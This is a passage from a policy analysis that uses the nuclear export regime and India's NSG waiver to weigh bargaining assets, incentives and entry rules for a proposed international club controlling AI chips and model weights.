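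AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the nuclear rules an "export cartel" and argues that such a cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get. According to the article, plutonium and enriched uranium met that test, but AI has no equivalent. Smugglers have taken advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

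However, Belfield reports between six and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the NSG's list, but only one to three for many steps in the AI supply chain. AI Frontiers also exaggerates how well suppliers controlled nuclear materials, since India and Pakistan both made their own. So an AI club could probably withhold chips more effectively than the NSG ever withheld nuclear goods, but perhaps not for long. An outsider that expects the chip monopoly to weaken has some reason to wait for better terms, although it would fall behind in the meantime.

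A club could fail politically even if it controlled the chips. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She notes the risk that a club of advanced countries would deepen global divisions, which is also a complaint about the nuclear rules. One of the works covers the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a rival could see an American-led AI club the same way.

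In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), Indian analysts at the Takshashila Institution compare the AI chip controls with earlier denials of nuclear, space and supercomputing technology. The institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) complains that Americans are debating a question that affects India while India has "no say in it".

### Which bargaining assets carry over

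In 2008 India had a powerful patron, a large market, its own reactors and bombs, an export record it could defend, plants it could open to inspectors, and rival suppliers eager for its business. Outsiders could use most of these assets to bargain over AI, but some would give them much less leverage than they gave India.

A powerful patron helps an outsider most when it makes the decision alone, as the United States does with chips. A patron would help less in the council that Scher and colleagues propose. The United States might sponsor India or Israel, and China might sponsor Pakistan, but each could veto the other's candidates. Vetoes like these can keep a country out for years, as India's long wait outside the NSG shows.

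India, Brazil, Indonesia and the EU have markets that AI companies want. When the United States left India out of the founding of Pax Silica in December 2025, NDTV's *India's Exclusion From US' Pax Silica Club Isn't A Snub* concluded that "markets get courted, but capability nodes get seats". India received an invitation the next month and signed sooner than Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, had expected. A large market may therefore count for more than NDTV thought, although India could also offer its engineers. Joining gave India no legal right to chips.

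China has the strongest home-grown capability of any likely outsider. O'Keefe admits that his club would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan also have capabilities that a chip club could hardly do without, so they would probably be members from the start.

A record of restraint is harder to use, because most governments have never had a dangerous AI system to keep to themselves. They can still show that they stop smuggling. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and then sends them to China. Singapore and Malaysia could build a record by catching such shipments. The UAE already has some record, since G42 removed its Huawei equipment. Trager and colleagues would judge regulators by their results as well as their laws, as the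 Financial Action Task Force does with measures against money laundering.

Partial inspection helped India because the country could separate its civilian reactors from its military ones. Governments already draw a similar line in their AI laws. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems made exclusively for military use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence because governments often do not publish their rules for it.

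An outsider could therefore offer to open its commercial data centres to inspectors and keep its military ones closed. But the same chips can serve both purposes, and a model trained in an inspected building can be copied to a closed one. Inspectors in India, by contrast, can account for each tonne of imported uranium. Scher and colleagues would rule out partial inspection by requiring every group of more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility.

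The main rival supplier is China, and O'Keefe expects his club to compete with China's "more laissez-faire offers". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a split that outsiders could exploit. Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Indonesia are large enough for both powers to court. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, wants Washington to keep working with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but with safeguards so that neither overtakes the United States in computing power. Using a rival supplier is risky, because Washington can refuse American chips to a state that has Chinese equipment. Desai (2026) argues in *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework* that India should keep some distance even after signing the agreement.

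Chad, Haiti and Malawi have almost none of these assets. Their markets are small, they have no chip industry, and a free Chinese model is of limited use without the chips and electricity to run it. They do have votes at the UN, which China has worked hard to win, and African countries could bargain as a bloc. Otherwise they depend on rules that apply regardless of bargaining power, such as a certificate that any country can earn with outside help.

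### What bargaining rewards

A simple model shows why an outside option matters. Suppose a deal between a club and an entrant is worth 100. Without a deal, the club gets 20 and the entrant gets 10, so the deal creates a gain of 70. If they split that gain equally, each gets 35 more than it would have had without a deal, which gives the entrant 45 and the club 55.

Now suppose the entrant first builds its own chips or models and could get 40 without a deal. The gain from a deal falls to 40, and the entrant gets 40 + 20 = 60.

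| Situation | Deal is worth | Club without a deal | Entrant without a deal | Entrant gets | Club gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant has a weak outside option | 100 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Entrant builds capability first | 100 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Entrant adds something useful to the club | 120 | 20 | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| Club manages better alone | 100 | 40 | 10 | 35 | 65 |

This creates a dangerous incentive for countries to build capability before they negotiate. The deal is still worth only 100, so the entrant's extra 15 comes from the club. If building the capability cost 10, the entrant would still gain 5, but the two sides together would lose 10. The harm could be greater with AI, because the capability might be a powerful model trained outside anyone's safety rules.

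A country that brings minerals, a chip-packaging plant or skilled engineers can make the deal more valuable for both sides, as in the third row. NDTV advised India to "climb the chokepoint ladder" before it sought entry. India could do that by making something the club needs or by acquiring the power to cut the club off, but only the first would benefit everyone.

The last row shows why founders might start with a small club. Trager and colleagues suggest that an agreement among a few countries could give its members a fallback in wider talks. If the founders can manage without a latecomer, they can offer it less to join.

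The club could try to offer an entrant concessions early, in return for not building capability. In the example, the entrant nets 50 if it spends 10 on building and then bargains for 60. An offer of 51 before it starts would leave it slightly better off, and the club would keep 49 instead of 40. But the club would have to trust the entrant not to build later and ask for more, and other outsiders would learn that they can win concessions by threatening to build.

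Refusing to bargain can strengthen a country's incentive to build up its outside option. An excluded country that raises its outside option from 10 to 40 gains 30, twice what it would gain if it expected a bargain. If the club instead offered 45 to every country that met its conditions, whatever its outside option, an entrant would gain nothing by building one up.

Fixed terms therefore look best, but only if the club sticks to them. If a country with an outside option of 40 turned down 45 and demanded 60, the club could agree and keep 40 for itself, or refuse and risk ending up with 20. The NSG's members faced a similar choice when India refused full-scope safeguards, and they made an exception. Exclusion also works better than the example suggests if the club can stop the country from getting chips elsewhere.

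### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, so a club cannot take back weights it has shared. Hatz cites research that finds no direct nuclear parallel to this kind of copying. O'Keefe worries that a country could join, collect chips and weights, and then leave with them. A club would therefore prefer to offer access to models that its own companies host, while an entrant that fears being cut off would prefer the weights.

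Better algorithms also weaken a promise to limit chips. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 81 times fewer in four years, or roughly 10²², the level below which their treaty requires no monitoring. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. An entrant that accepts a cap on chips also gives up less each year, unless the club lowers the cap.

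Private companies hold most of the technology, so outsiders can also bargain with them directly, as G42 did with Microsoft. But a government's permission does not oblige a company to sell. Nuclear trade is similar in this respect, since private reactor builders stayed out of India even after the waiver.

India waited three years for its NSG waiver, but the United States dropped its three-tier rule on chip exports after four months. A club that took years over each application would be judging countries on outdated models and chips. Scher and colleagues propose letting the head of their technical body change some limits immediately, with the changes standing for up to thirty days before the council has to approve them.

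Article IV of the NPT gives countries a claim to peaceful nuclear technology, but no treaty gives them a similar right to AI, so outsiders cannot accuse an AI club of breaking a promise. But outsiders have made no promises about AI either, so they could still ask for something in return for restraint. Most developing countries had little left to trade when the nuclear suppliers added further conditions, because they had already renounced nuclear weapons.

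Outsiders may also be less willing to accept inspectors for AI than they were for nuclear technology. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that countries accepted costly IAEA inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Governments do not yet agree to the same extent about the risk from AI. A country that doubts the danger is more likely to see safety conditions as an excuse to hold it back.

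Even a willing country would have trouble proving that it was keeping its promises. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls assume officials can check how buyers use the chips, detect resale through third countries and stop banned users from renting the same computing power online. The controls provide none of these abilities. O'Keefe says nobody knows whether governments can monitor AI at an acceptable cost. A study that Hatz reviews gives more reason for hope, provided inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Until those methods exist, an AI outsider will gain less by promising to accept inspections than India did, and suppliers will probably ask for more intrusive guarantees, as Washington has in the Gulf.

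### Choosing an entry rule

| Rule | Safety | Fairness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict exclusion | Fewest holders of dangerous technology, but no inspections outside | Poor | No applications to decide |
| Fixed criteria | Good if inspectors can check them | Same test for every country | Slow to agree, then quick |
| Exceptions | Depends on what each entrant gives up | Favours friends and strong bargainers | Quick with a powerful patron |
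| Majority vote | Members can overrule a justified warning | No single rival can block, but popular applicants do better | Fairly quick |
| Staged rights | Members can stop if the entrant breaks its word | Fair only with published steps and deadlines | Quick first step, slow last one |

The case for strict exclusion is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear trade. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of one country outside their treaty building a superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. If they are right, an AI club might not survive the kind of mistake about one applicant that the NSG could.

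Theft is a more ordinary reason for caution. If each holder of a dangerous model had a 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 10% with five holders and 18% with ten. The 2% is invented, but the risk grows with the number of holders whatever the true figure.

These arguments apply mainly to sharing the weights of the most dangerous models. They are weaker against letting a country use a hosted model, and they do not justify rejecting an offer of inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues, who take the risks very seriously, direct their denial policy at terrorists and "small pariah states". They expect the major powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. So their case for exclusion does not cover most countries that might apply.

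Fixed criteria would give those countries a target, but only if meeting them guaranteed entry, which it does not in the NSG. An AI club could commit to admitting any applicant that a separate body certifies. Trager and colleagues want that body's board to include both countries with advanced AI and countries with less advanced AI, partly to stop members from using the body for unrelated political ends. Whoever updates the criteria would still have a lot of influence, because limits on chips and training soon go out of date.

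A majority vote would stop one rival from keeping an applicant out indefinitely. India counted at least 32 supporters in Seoul, two-thirds of the NSG, so a two-thirds rule would have let it in if they had all voted as they spoke. But a vote can't force a supplier to sell, and if an AI club admitted a country against American wishes, Washington could still refuse it the chips. Trager and colleagues consider giving powerful countries weighted votes or permanent seats, at some cost to fairness, because those countries might not join otherwise.

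Granting rights in stages suits a technology that members cannot fully inspect. It would make sense to start with the rights the club can most easily take back. A new member could first use hosted models, then buy chips for monitored data centres, and receive model weights only much later, if at all. According to Fudan University, the US government drafted and then withdrew a similar plan for buyers in 2026, under which licensing decisions would depend on how much computing power a company wanted.

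A country joining in stages risks being kept on probation permanently. The club could reduce this risk by publishing the conditions for each stage, setting a deadline for its own decision and giving reasons for a refusal. An exception to the standard terms does not give the entrant this protection, but it may be the only way to reach a quick deal with a country that already has dangerous capabilities and will not accept those terms.

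Under a consensus rule, a new member could block every later applicant. Grossi's draft for the NSG tried to prevent this only with an unenforceable promise. An AI club could let new members vote on technical rules from the start but give them no veto over admissions. Founders would find that limit harder to defend if they kept a veto themselves.
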